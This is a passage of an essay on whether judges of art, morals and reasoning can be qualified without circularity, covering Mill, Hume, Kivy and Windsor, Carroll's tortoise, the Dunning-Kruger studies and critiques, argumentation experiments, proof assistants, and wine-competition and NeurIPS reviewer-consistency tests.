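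Confidence tricksters are a difficulty for Plato, because they need to recognise kind and trusting people in order to rob them. The ledger also records only predictions, so it can show who correctly predicts when people will be honest, but not whether honesty is worth having, which is what Homer's admirers and Fénelon's would disagree about.

### Mill's people who have tried both

John Stuart Mill described qualified judges without mentioning the right verdict. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just greater in amount. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. A fool's preference for his own pleasures over those of Socrates doesn't count, because he has experienced only his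 own.

Mill's test isn't circular as it stands, because we can find out whether a person has experienced two pleasures without knowing which is better. The problem is how he treats exceptions. He knew that many people who love poetry when young later settle for lazier pleasures. He replied that they have lost the capacity for the higher ones, which dies easily without use, and he doubted that anyone still equally open to both had ever calmly chosen the lower.

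Suppose that 100 people have tried both poetry and quiz shows, and 60 prefer poetry. If we decide that the other 40 must have lost their capacity for poetry, the remaining judges are unanimous. But we have used the answer to choose the judges, and someone who loved quiz shows could disqualify the 60 who prefer poetry in the same way.

Mill can avoid this by testing the capacity separately. We could give each of the 40 a poem he hasn't seen and find out whether he enjoys it and notices what is in it. If he does, his vote for quiz shows counts. Mill might lose his near-unanimity, but his test would be fair. Anyone who appoints judges by experience should likewise decide who is qualified before seeing how they vote.

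### Hume's true judges

Hume faced the problem in art. He thought that beauty exists in the mind of the person contemplating a thing, yet he also thought it absurd to rank the minor poet Ogilby as Milton's equal. He therefore looked for a standard of taste and found it in the joint verdict of "true judges", who have strong sense, a delicate taste improved by practice and comparison, and no prejudice.

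Hume anticipated the objection. "By what marks are they to be known?" he asks of good judges, and he admits that the question is embarrassing. He answers that whether a particular person has the qualities of a good judge is a question of fact. People may argue about it, but they can produce evidence, as they do about other facts.

Peter Kivy examined this answer in a 1967 essay, which Babich (2019) reprints in *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. Kivy sets out the alleged circle in three steps: good art is what good critics approve, good critics have five qualities, and the people with those qualities are the ones who approve good art. He tries to break the circle at the last step by finding signs of the qualities outside art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, thinks this fails for delicacy, the most important quality, and instead breaks the circle at the first step by identifying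 good art without the critics.

Scholars also disagree about whether Hume's true judges are real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a reading on which they are ideal critics who never disagree. On that view, a standard could exist even if no one could say who met it. But a gallery choosing a judge needs a real person, so Kivy's and Windsor's methods are more useful here.

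Suppose a gallery wants someone to choose figurative paintings, and Anna applies.

### Checking the critic's qualities

Under Kivy's method, the gallery first checks whether Anna has good sense and is free from prejudice, which it can do without knowing which paintings are good. To test her good sense, it can ask her to summarise a complicated argument and have someone check the summary against the original. To test for prejudice, it can ask her to rank a set of paintings without the artists' names, and to rank them again a month later with names attached, some of them false. She fails if her ranking changes to favour her friends.

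Delicacy is harder to test for. For Hume, it means senses so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they pick out every ingredient. Kivy saw that if the gallery judged Anna's delicacy by her ability to find the beauties in good art, the test would be circular again. He turned to an earlier essay in which Hume connects delicacy of taste with delicacy of passion, a strong emotional response to the events of life. If Anna is easily moved by good news and by insults, the gallery may reasonably suppose that she has delicate taste.

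This is weak evidence. Kivy says that the sign may not work in every case, and he bases it on Hume's remark that women have more delicate passions than men and also more delicate taste in dress. Windsor notes that Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for delicate passions, which suggests that many people have delicate passions without delicate taste.

Kivy conceded that practice and comparison are circular too. Hume describes practice as frequent study of a kind of beauty, and comparison as setting different degrees of excellence side by side. On Kivy's view, the gallery couldn't check whether Anna had done either without already knowing which works were beautiful or excellent.

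He probably conceded too much. Windsor argues that a critic needs only to have studied enough works of enough different kinds, including bad ones, because someone who had seen only masterpieces wouldn't know how much blame a poor painting deserved. The gallery can count the exhibitions Anna has reviewed and check how many periods and styles they covered. That record shows only that she has had the opportunity to learn, just as the number of operations a surgeon has done doesn't prove that the surgeon does them well.

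Even if the gallery could measure all five qualities, it might doubt that they were the right five. Kivy called this a regress. Two people who disagree about a poem may appeal to a critic's good sense, but calling it good sense already expresses approval, so they have a second evaluation to argue about. The encyclopedia reports that more recent commentators have tended to follow Kivy in seeing a regress where earlier ones saw a circle.

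Windsor answers that this kind of regress doesn't arise, because people can check against facts whether someone has good sense or is prejudiced. But he agrees there is a deeper question about why these qualities make someone a good judge of art. Hume says everybody values them. Windsor doubts that they suit every art, since some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them at length.

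The practical weakness appears when a second candidate, Ben, has the same qualities as Anna but rejects half the paintings she admires. Hume expected some disagreement of this kind, saying that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that such preferences are innocent. So Anna and Ben may both be good critics. But one of them may have no eye for painting, and the gallery can't use Kivy's method to find out which.

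### Starting from works that have lasted

Windsor's method begins with paintings. Hume observed that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. A bad poet may be fashionable for a while because he has powerful friends, but foreigners and later generations have no reason to flatter him. Philosophers say that a work that keeps pleasing people across countries and centuries has passed the test of time, which gives us a reason to think it good without first identifying the true judges.

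The gallery can't test Anna by asking only whether she likes the works that have passed, because everyone knows they are supposed to be good. A story Hume takes from *Don Quixote* shows what else the gallery needs. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.

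Hume says the kinsmen's taste was just as delicate before anyone found the key, but it would have been harder to prove. The key proves that they detected something real, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse. Windsor thinks Hume fills this gap for art with general rules. Critics draw these rules from works that have lasted, by observing which qualities please or displease when they are strong and on their own. They can then test whether a person responds to the same qualities when they are faint or mixed with others.

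Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* the far hand of the disciple with outstretched arms is too large for its distance. The other accepts that a hand's size should fit its distance, looks again, and admits he had missed the flaw. If this keeps happening, he has good reason to think his companion has the more delicate taste.

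The gallery could turn this into a test for Anna. An artist would copy each of 12 little-known paintings in an old style twice, once faithfully and once with a small fault, such as an oversized hand or a slightly unbalanced figure. Anna would then say which copy in each pair she likes better. If she were guessing, she would have about a 2% chance of choosing the faithful copy at least ten times. Asking which copy she likes, instead of where the fault is, tests her feeling as well as her eyesight, and Windsor holds that delicacy requires both.

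A good score would be better evidence of taste than a tendency to cry, but only about faults of this sort. As Windsor says, finding an oversized hand does little to establish how good the whole painting is. The rule also depends on the style. A large hand is a fault in an Italian baroque painting but may not be one in a cubist painting, so Anna's score will be of little use to the gallery if it mostly buys experimental work.

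The method also puts critics who are ahead of their time at a disadvantage. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered his reputation only in the early twentieth. A critic who praised him in 1800 could have pointed to little lasting approval. In another essay in Babich's collection, Christopher MacLachlan points out that the key vindicated two tasters against the crowd, whereas Hume uses the rules to bring an unusual critic back into line with established opinion.

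The test's independence is also questionable. People usually credit the recovery of Caravaggio's reputation to the critic Roberto Longhi. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who started the admiration, so long as it became general and lasted. But it does matter if later admirers were only repeating what Longhi had told them, because they would add no more evidence than a guru's disciples. Hume himself writes that people of delicate taste influence everyone else, and that each convert to a great poet makes further converts.

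Hume would reply that many people who can't find a beauty for themselves can still enjoy it once someone points it out. If so, they aren't merely repeating the critic, and their pleasure is some evidence that the beauty is there. But the European schoolmasters who taught Homer for two thousand years because their own masters did provide much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Windsor complains that nearly all of Hume's examples come from the Western classical tradition, and suggests that separate artistic worlds may have separate standards.

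A gallery that buys traditional paintings does best to use both methods, because each can reveal a problem the other would miss. The first can show that Anna changes her mind when she sees a friend's name, and the paired copies can show that she can't tell good paintings from bad. A gallery that buys experimental work may have to rely almost entirely on the first method.

### Whether either method works for morals

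Hume's test of time works badly for morals. Slavery had respectable defenders in many countries for more than two thousand years. The test works for poems because the people with personal reasons to praise or attack the poet, his friends and enemies, eventually die. But slave-owners left their slaves to their children, who then had the same reason to approve of slavery. The slaves had the best reason to object, but they left far fewer records of what they thought.

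Hume doesn't apply the test to morals. He thinks the lack of humanity in some of Homer's heroes is a real fault in the poems, although readers had long admired them. He adds that a man confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it to please any writer. This lets a modern reader reject old cruelties, but a confident bigot could follow the same advice.

Checking the judge's qualities works better. Kivy notes that Hume already required impartiality in morals, where a feeling counts as moral only if we consider a person's character without reference to our own interest. To test for this, a court could give a magistrate the same case twice, some months apart, with the rich and poor parties swapped. A clerk could compare the two decisions without having a view on which was right.

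An impartial person can still have terrible principles. A fanatic who wants heretics burned may sincerely say that he should burn too if he became one, and he would pass the magistrate's test. Homer's admirers and Fénelon's might also pass, since people in both groups could be sensible, well informed and fair, and still disagree about whether Ulysses should have lied. An ethics committee can use such tests to reject candidates who favour their friends. To choose among the rest, the people making the appointment have to rely on their own moral judgement, and they should say so when they announce their choice.

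## Judging reasoning with reasoning

Someone who doubts a committee's judgement can ask for its reasons, but then he has to judge those reasons. The maxim that only a rational man can judge reasonings is about this kind of judging, and Lewis thinks it does not have the fault he found in the claim about poets.

His reason is that nobody judges reasoning from the outside, because a criticism of an argument is itself an argument. He therefore calls the maxim "analytical", meaning true by definition, like "all widows have been married". It amounts to little more than "only people who can reason can reason", and he compares it to "only the poet can make poetry", which nobody disputes. But "only the poet can criticize" links two different activities, so we would have to look at actual critics to find out whether it is true.

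### What the definition leaves open

This reply works if "rational" means able to reason at all. But nearly every adult is rational in that sense, so the maxim excludes almost nobody and can't help a juror decide which of two barristers argued better.

If "rational" means good at reasoning, the maxim is no longer true by definition. A man who usually reasons badly may still reason well enough to notice that a salesman has counted the same saving twice, even if he can't work out the right price himself. Whether people can recognise good arguments that they could not have produced is therefore a question of fact, as is whether non-poets can recognise good poems.

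Lewis also goes too far when he says that reasoning is never judged from outside. Suppose an engineer calculates that a shelf will hold 80 kilograms, and it collapses under 50. Anyone who sees this can conclude that either her premises or her reasoning was wrong. Reaching that conclusion requires a little reasoning, but no knowledge of engineering. We can test most reasoning in this way, by using one kind to check another. The difficulty remains for the few basic steps that every kind of reasoning uses.

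### Achilles and the tortoise

Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about one of these steps. In this short dialogue by the author of *Alice in Wonderland*, the tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

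The tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing statement, and the tortoise agrees, provided Achilles writes it down as C. The tortoise now accepts A, B and C, and asks why he must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise points out that he hasn't granted that statement either, so Achilles writes it down as D. When the narrator comes back some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one.

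No logician replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), but philosophers now treat it as a classic. The usual diagnosis is that Achilles should never have written down C. A rule of inference permits a person to move from some statements to another, and it can't do that if it is just one more statement on the list. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* likewise says that axioms alone, however good, are not enough to establish anything. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

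The tortoise wants every inference certified before anyone relies on it, and the circularity objection requires the same of every judge. Good reasoners don't need this certification any more than good judges do. But Winch's remark that learning to infer is learning to do something doesn't distinguish good inferences from bad ones, because it is also true of a gambler who has learned to infer that red is due after a run of black.

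### Rules that support themselves

We might hope to prove that a basic rule is sound, such as modus ponens, the rule that the tortoise refused to use. It lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The obvious proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that "P" is true and "if P then Q" is true.
2. If "if P then Q" is true, then Q is true if P is. This is what "if" means.
3. So Q is true if P is (from 1 and 2).
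4. So Q is true (from 1 and 3).

Steps 3 and 4 both use modus ponens. The philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished this from ordinary begging the question, because the rule's soundness is assumed only in drawing the inferences and is not one of the premises. Paul Boghossian calls such an argument rule-circular.

Dummett accepted that a rule-circular argument could not persuade anyone who doubted the rule, but he thought it could explain to someone who already used the rule why it works. Boghossian argued that it can also justify belief in the rule, but only if the person is entitled to use the rule without first defending it. In his view, we are entitled to use modus ponens because someone who never reasoned that way would not understand the word "if". This account of meaning gives him a reason to exclude bad rules, but it is also the source of the entitlement, so the circular argument adds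 little.

People defend induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue, in a similar way. They rely on induction itself when they argue that it will probably work in future because it has mostly worked in the past.

Counter-induction is the rule of expecting observed patterns to stop. A man who follows it has predicted every morning for 30 years that the sun won't rise, and he has been wrong about 11,000 times. When we tell him this, he agrees, but says that a rule that has failed so often is bound to succeed tomorrow. This follows from his rule, so his argument is rule-circular in the same way as the inductive one.

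Bad deductive rules can support themselves equally well. Susan Haack pointed out that we could use the same method to defend the fallacy of inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q", which would let us conclude that it has rained because rain wets the street and the street is wet. We start with the premises that "Q" is true if "P" and "if P then Q" are true, and that "Q" is in fact true. We then use the fallacy itself to conclude that "P" is true. So we can't tell good rules from bad ones by whether they support themselves, just as Alston found that we can't tell eyesight from crystal-ball gazing by whether each gives itself a good record.

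The case is different when a rule fails its own test. Take the rule that we should accept only what a laboratory experiment has confirmed. No experiment has confirmed that rule, so we should not accept it, whether or not it is correct. A prize committee can easily apply the same test to its rules for choosing judges. If those rules would have disqualified its own members, it has to change the rules or replace the members.

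Induction could have failed this test, which counts slightly in its favour. If most of its predictions had been wrong, anyone reasoning inductively would have concluded that it would keep failing. Counter-induction passes because its predictions have failed, and counter-inductive reasoning takes past failure as a sign of future success. If it became successful, anyone using it would have to predict that it was about to stop working. The record therefore shows that induction has done better so far, but we have to use induction to conclude that it will do better in the future.

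### Adjusting rules and cases to each other

Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), proposed that we stop looking for a foundation for rules of inference. He thought we justify rules by their agreement with the particular inferences we accept, and those inferences by their agreement with the rules. When they conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls later called the result reflective equilibrium.

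For example, a 98-year-old man might hold the rule that the more often something has happened, the more likely it is to happen again. He has woken up on some 36,000 mornings, so the rule implies that he is almost certain to wake tomorrow, and that his chances improve every day. He rejects that inference and amends the rule to take account of what has happened to other people his age. In another case he may keep the rule and give up the inference. If he feels that his daughter, who has three girls, is due for a boy, he may drop the idea when he remembers that the sex of one child doesn't affect the sex of the next.

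Goodman admitted that this was circular but called the circle virtuous. It has an advantage over a rule that merely supports itself, because the rule and the cases can conflict, and when they do, one of them has to change.

The main objection to Goodman's account is that a person's rules and judgements about cases can agree and both be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made this objection in 1980, using research on how people reason. Many people expect a boy after three girls, and they also accept the general principle that luck evens out when someone states it. Their rule fits their judgement about the case, so on Goodman's account they seem to be justified.

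Stich and Nisbett suggested that when we call a rule of reasoning justified, we mean that it fits the considered practice of the people we regard as experts. This lets us side with statistics over the gambler's belief that luck evens out, but it also brings back the expert-only claim, since the gambler must use his own reasoning to find out who the experts on reasoning are. He would do better to look up 1,000 families whose first three children were girls and count how many of the fourth children were boys. He would find that about half were. He can do this with ordinary arithmetic and without assuming that luck evens out, so it is an outside check on that belief, though not on reasoning in general.

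### Students who graded one another

If bad reasoners can't tell when they are reasoning badly, this check may never occur to them. The best-known evidence that they can't comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which argues that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to recognise when somebody has done it well.

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In the first, 65 students rated jokes and were scored by their agreement with professional comedians. Eight comedians supplied ratings, but Kruger and Dunning had to leave out one who disagreed with the others, so the question of who can judge applies even to this panel. The remaining studies used logic and grammar, where there are right answers. The bottom quarter of the students always greatly overestimated how well they had done. In the second study's logic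 test, for instance, they scored on average at the 12th percentile, above only 12% of the group, but put their scores at the 62nd.

The third study is the most useful for anyone choosing judges, because it tested whether weak students could judge other people. Four to six weeks after 84 students took a 20-question grammar test, the 17 weakest and 19 of the strongest came back. Each received five other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers were right on each. The strong students' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the scores, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8.

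Kruger and Dunning then showed everyone their own tests again. After seeing how many mistakes other people made, the strong students ranked themselves higher. The weak students had just read better answers than theirs but did not lower their opinion of themselves.

This supports a moderate version of the expert-only claim. Weak students were worse judges, but a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero, and several of them together might have produced a usable ranking. The groups were also small, and the difference between the correlations only just reached statistical significance. The task also made a link between doing and judging more likely, because the students had no answer key and so had to answer each multiple-choice question again to grade it.

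In the fourth study, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles. Those in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of them on average but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then took a lesson of about ten minutes in how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did something unrelated. When the weak students reviewed their own answers, those who had taken the lesson correctly marked an average of 9.3 of the ten as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The lesson quickly taught the weak students to see their mistakes, but Kruger and Dunning remark that by then these students were no longer incompetent.

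Kruger and Dunning expect the pattern where knowing about a thing is most of what it takes to do it, as with grammar, but not everywhere. Many basketball coaches understand tactics perfectly but could never play well. Art appraisers can value fine calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. Lewis's critic, who knows a great deal about poetry and writes none, could claim to be in the same position.

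### How much of the effect is statistical

Critics have focused on the finding that weak performers overrate themselves. In an article carried by Fortune (2023), Scientific American and Social Science Space, the mathematician Eric Gaze describes reproducing this finding with random data. He and his colleagues simulated 1,154 students, giving each a random test score and a random estimate of their own rank. On average, students in the bottom quarter of such a group outscore 12.5% of the others, but their random estimates average 50%, so they seem to overrate themselves by 37.5 points.

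This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measure to have less extreme scores on another. Kruger and Dunning knew about it and answered that regression alone would make the top quarter underrate itself as much as the bottom quarter overrated itself, which did not happen. But most people also think they are better than average. If everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter will be 52.5 points too high on average and the top quarter 22.5 points too low, even though nobody is more self-aware than anyone else. A later chapter, *Dunning Kruger Effect*, calls this type of explanation "noise plus bias".

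Using percentiles makes the contrast look larger. In the second study's logic test, the weakest students overestimated their percentile rank by 50 points and the strongest underestimated theirs by 18. When the same students estimated how many of the 20 questions they had got right, the weakest guessed 4.6 too many and the strongest 2.9 too few. Social Science Space's version of Gaze's article reports other research in which only 16.5% of weak students clearly overestimated themselves.

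*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* makes a related objection, that the usual analysis compares a number with itself. Researchers measure overconfidence by subtracting people's scores from their self-ratings, then report that people with low scores are overconfident. Hwang, Brennan and Kim did something similar in *Language Adaptation and Metacognition in Non-Native-English-Speaking STEM Teaching Assistants*, which followed teaching assistants through repeated tests of spoken English. They subtracted test scores from confidence and found that the most overconfident assistants had the lowest scores. Some of this pattern was inevitable, because a lower score makes the difference larger.

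These criticisms establish less than their titles suggest. Gaze's simulation shows only that the famous graph can appear even if weak students are no less self-aware than strong ones. His simulated students have no idea how good they are, so a real group that behaved like them would be a bad source of judges. The simulation also doesn't undermine the grading exercise, because the correlations of 0.37 and 0.66 compare students' opinions of other people's tests with the true scores and don't involve self-ratings.

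Later studies have tried to separate the explanations. *Dunning–Kruger effect*, an encyclopedia article, describes a 2006 study of whether task difficulty causes the errors. The study found that the best performers misjudged their rank most on hard tasks. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski analysed intelligence-test scores with methods that avoid the artefact, and concluded that the effect was mostly statistical. A year later, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated the grammar and logic studies with thousands of people and found that weak performers were less able to tell whether they had answered a question correctly.

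The dispute was still unresolved when Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, asked again whether the effect is real. The most defensible position in 2026 is that much of the original gap comes from regression to the mean and people's general tendency to think well of themselves, while the size of any extra blindness among the unskilled is unsettled and probably varies with the task. A selection committee doesn't need to settle that question. It shouldn't treat a candidate's confidence as evidence of ability, or assume that a confident candidate is a fool.

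### Recognising an answer once someone explains it

Kruger and Dunning's students saw other people's answers but not their reasons. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gave participants the reasons as well.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris tried three short problems that tempt people into a wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After each problem, the student read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of who that person was or how sure they had been. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument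 for the wrong one, nobody changed.

A second experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Only 19 of 215 people recruited online got this right for the right reason. Of the 166 who made the usual mistake, 65 switched after reading one argument, and 62 of those could then explain the answer correctly.

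Trouche and colleagues tested whether the argument had persuaded people just because it sounded clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that the same words no longer proved anything. This time, the argument persuaded only one of the 26 people who had the right answer. They also worried that they had picked unusually good arguments, so they drew five at random from those that participants had written. These persuaded 41 of 83 people.

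A large minority of the people who couldn't solve the puzzle could recognise its solution, although Kruger and Dunning's theory might lead us to expect that they couldn't. This counts heavily against the strict expert-only claim for problems like this one. Still, more than half of those who were wrong stayed wrong after reading a correct argument, so a layman's failure to be convinced is only weak evidence against an argument.

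Discussion works better than a printed note. Trouche and colleagues gave the puzzle about Linda to students in Neuchâtel, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 of the groups they analysed where at least one member had solved it alone, the whole group adopted that answer. In five of these groups, a single student had to persuade everyone else. In four of the 11, the most confident member had initially been wrong. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two new versions on their own, so many had learned the reasoning rather than simply giving way. Trouche and colleagues left out one group that had rejected a correct member's answer, on the defensible ground that a widow may count as neither married nor unmarried.

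In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. This fits the behaviour of the weak grammar students, who read better answers and learned nothing from them.

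Mercier explains such results by an asymmetry between producing arguments and evaluating them. People are easily satisfied with the reasons they give for their own views but demand more of other people's, especially when they disagree. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to help most when group members want the same outcome but disagree. Few people expect it to help as much as it does. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in six studies that even specialists underestimated the improvement (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

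All these puzzles have answers that someone can demonstrate in a few lines. When an answer is harder to demonstrate, people may accept whichever one is put forward most confidently. Trouche and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted that partner's answer. The bad arguments in the Paris and online experiments came from ordinary people making a common mistake. A coached expert witness may argue a bad case much better, and the experiments don't show that a juror could resist such an argument.

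### Checking a proof that you couldn't have found

Judging is easiest to separate from doing in mathematics. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 may require trying to divide it by 23 prime numbers, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

Proofs are also easier to check than to find. If there are ten possible moves at each of 20 steps, a person looking for a proof faces 10²⁰ sequences, of which perhaps only a few reach the theorem. A person checking a finished proof has 20 steps to examine.

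This assumes that the author has written down every step. Mathematicians almost never do, and filling a gap can take as much skill as the author had. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After several years of checking, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of it.

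Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal proof, which they finished in 2014. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules. If line 12 is "P" and line 15 is "if P then Q", line 16 may be "Q". A clerk could confirm this without knowing what P and Q mean, so he could check a proof about spheres without knowing any geometry.

Programs called proof assistants do the clerk's work. Many of them have a small core, the kernel, which checks every step of a proof, and a much larger body of software that helps people search for proofs. A fault in the larger part may waste a mathematician's time, but it can't get a false step past the kernel. The kernel of HOL Light, one of the assistants that Hales's team used, is about 400 lines long, so several people can read all of it. The kernel also avoids Achilles's mistake, because it applies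 modus ponens instead of adding it to the proof as another line.

A user still has to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. He can reduce the risk of accepting a faulty proof by running it through a second checker, provided that different people wrote that checker without copying the first.

He also has to trust the axioms and rules, and a proof within the system cannot justify that trust. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. So if the system behind his proof assistant proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent, and mathematicians would have good reason to stop using it.

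The kernel also can't check whether the theorem states what its author meant. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, a convention that saves trouble elsewhere. Someone who forgets this may get a valid proof of a statement they didn't intend. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the theorem and its definitions, though these may take up only a page even if the proof would fill a thousand.

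Hardly anyone could write out an argument about a diagnosis or a bridge in this form. But an editor whose two referees disagree can borrow part of the method. If one referee says a paper's argument fails, she can ask him which step fails and why, and show his answer to the author and the other referee. She may be able to follow a dispute about one step even if she couldn't assess the whole paper. A referee who says he found no mistakes has no such step to show her, so she has to rely much more on his track record.

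## Checking judges against one another when there is no answer key

The editor needs an answer key to compile a referee's track record. This is a set of cases whose right verdicts she knows without relying on the judges she is testing. According to *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, the fields where experts work seldom have such a key, and "that's why experts are needed in the first place".

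Without a key, she can still compare verdicts with one another. She can show one judge the same case twice, count how often several judges agree, or ask the judges to rate one another. These methods can expose careless or erratic judges, but judges who all make the same mistake can pass every one of them.

### Showing a judge the same case twice

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports a test of this kind. From 2005 to 2008, between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle, without being told which ones they were.

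About 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that the other 80% also varied, but less widely. The judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked, so a winemaker learns more from a poor score than from a gold medal.

In a later paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested a pass mark of 0.7 on Cohen's weighted kappa. This measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of scores match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either of the two studies he considered would qualify as experts by this standard.

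A repeat test can show the highest accuracy a judge could have. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases, sees them all again, and reverses himself on 30. In each of those 30 cases, he was right once and wrong once. So at least 30 of his 200 verdicts were wrong, and his accuracy is at most 85%. Anyone can work this out without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

The test can't establish a minimum for his accuracy. If he gives the same verdict both times on all 100 cases, he may be right about all of them or none. Consistency is therefore necessary for a good judge but not sufficient.

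A judge can also be perfectly consistent by giving every wine 80 points. To account for this, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau developed an index that divides a judge's discrimination, meaning how differently he responds to different cases, by his inconsistency, meaning how differently he responds to repeats of the same case. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) describes the index, called CWS after the statistician William Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau.

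Cochran had proposed a ratio of this kind, the F-ratio. Suppose two judges each taste three wines twice.

| Judge | First wine | Second wine | Third wine | F-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mora | 68, 72 | 78, 82 | 88, 92 | 25 |
| Finch | 77, 81 | 78, 82 | 79, 83 | 0.25 |

Each judge's two scores for a wine always differ by four points, so a simple repeat test would rate the judges equally. But Mora's average scores for the three wines are 70, 80 and 90, while Finch's are 79, 80 and 81. Finch's two scores for the same wine differ by more than his averages for different wines do, so his scores contain almost no information about which wine he prefers.

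The index excludes the judge who gives everything 80, but it doesn't exclude one who consistently scores the wrong thing. A man who scored red wines by how dark they were would tell them apart easily and give nearly the same scores the next day. His ratio might be far higher than Mora's, even if darkness had nothing to do with quality. The editor should therefore use the index to reject judges with low ratios, not to rank the ones who pass.

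A repeat test also fails if the judge recognises the case, since he can then repeat his verdict from memory. This danger is smaller than it sounds. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers who handled them noticed. The journals reviewed nine of the papers again and rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

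That experiment tested journals rather than individual reviewers, because the second reviewers were generally different people from the first. Unless the journals' standards had changed a great deal in between, they must have been wrong either to print the papers or to reject them, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested its own judges in this way. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the experiment.

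The chairs for 2021 repeated the experiment with more papers. They did not tell the reviewers that a second committee was reading the same paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

| Result | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
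| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement if the committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers by drawing lots would disagree on only 35.1% of them, because both would reject most papers. The real committees in 2021 disagreed about a third less often, which would give them an unweighted kappa of about 0.35. That is well below Hodgson's pass mark, although judges find it harder to agree with strangers than with themselves.

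An author whose paper was accepted has more reason to be humble than the overall disagreement rate of 23% suggests. In 2021, 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, while only 14.9% of rejected papers would have been accepted.

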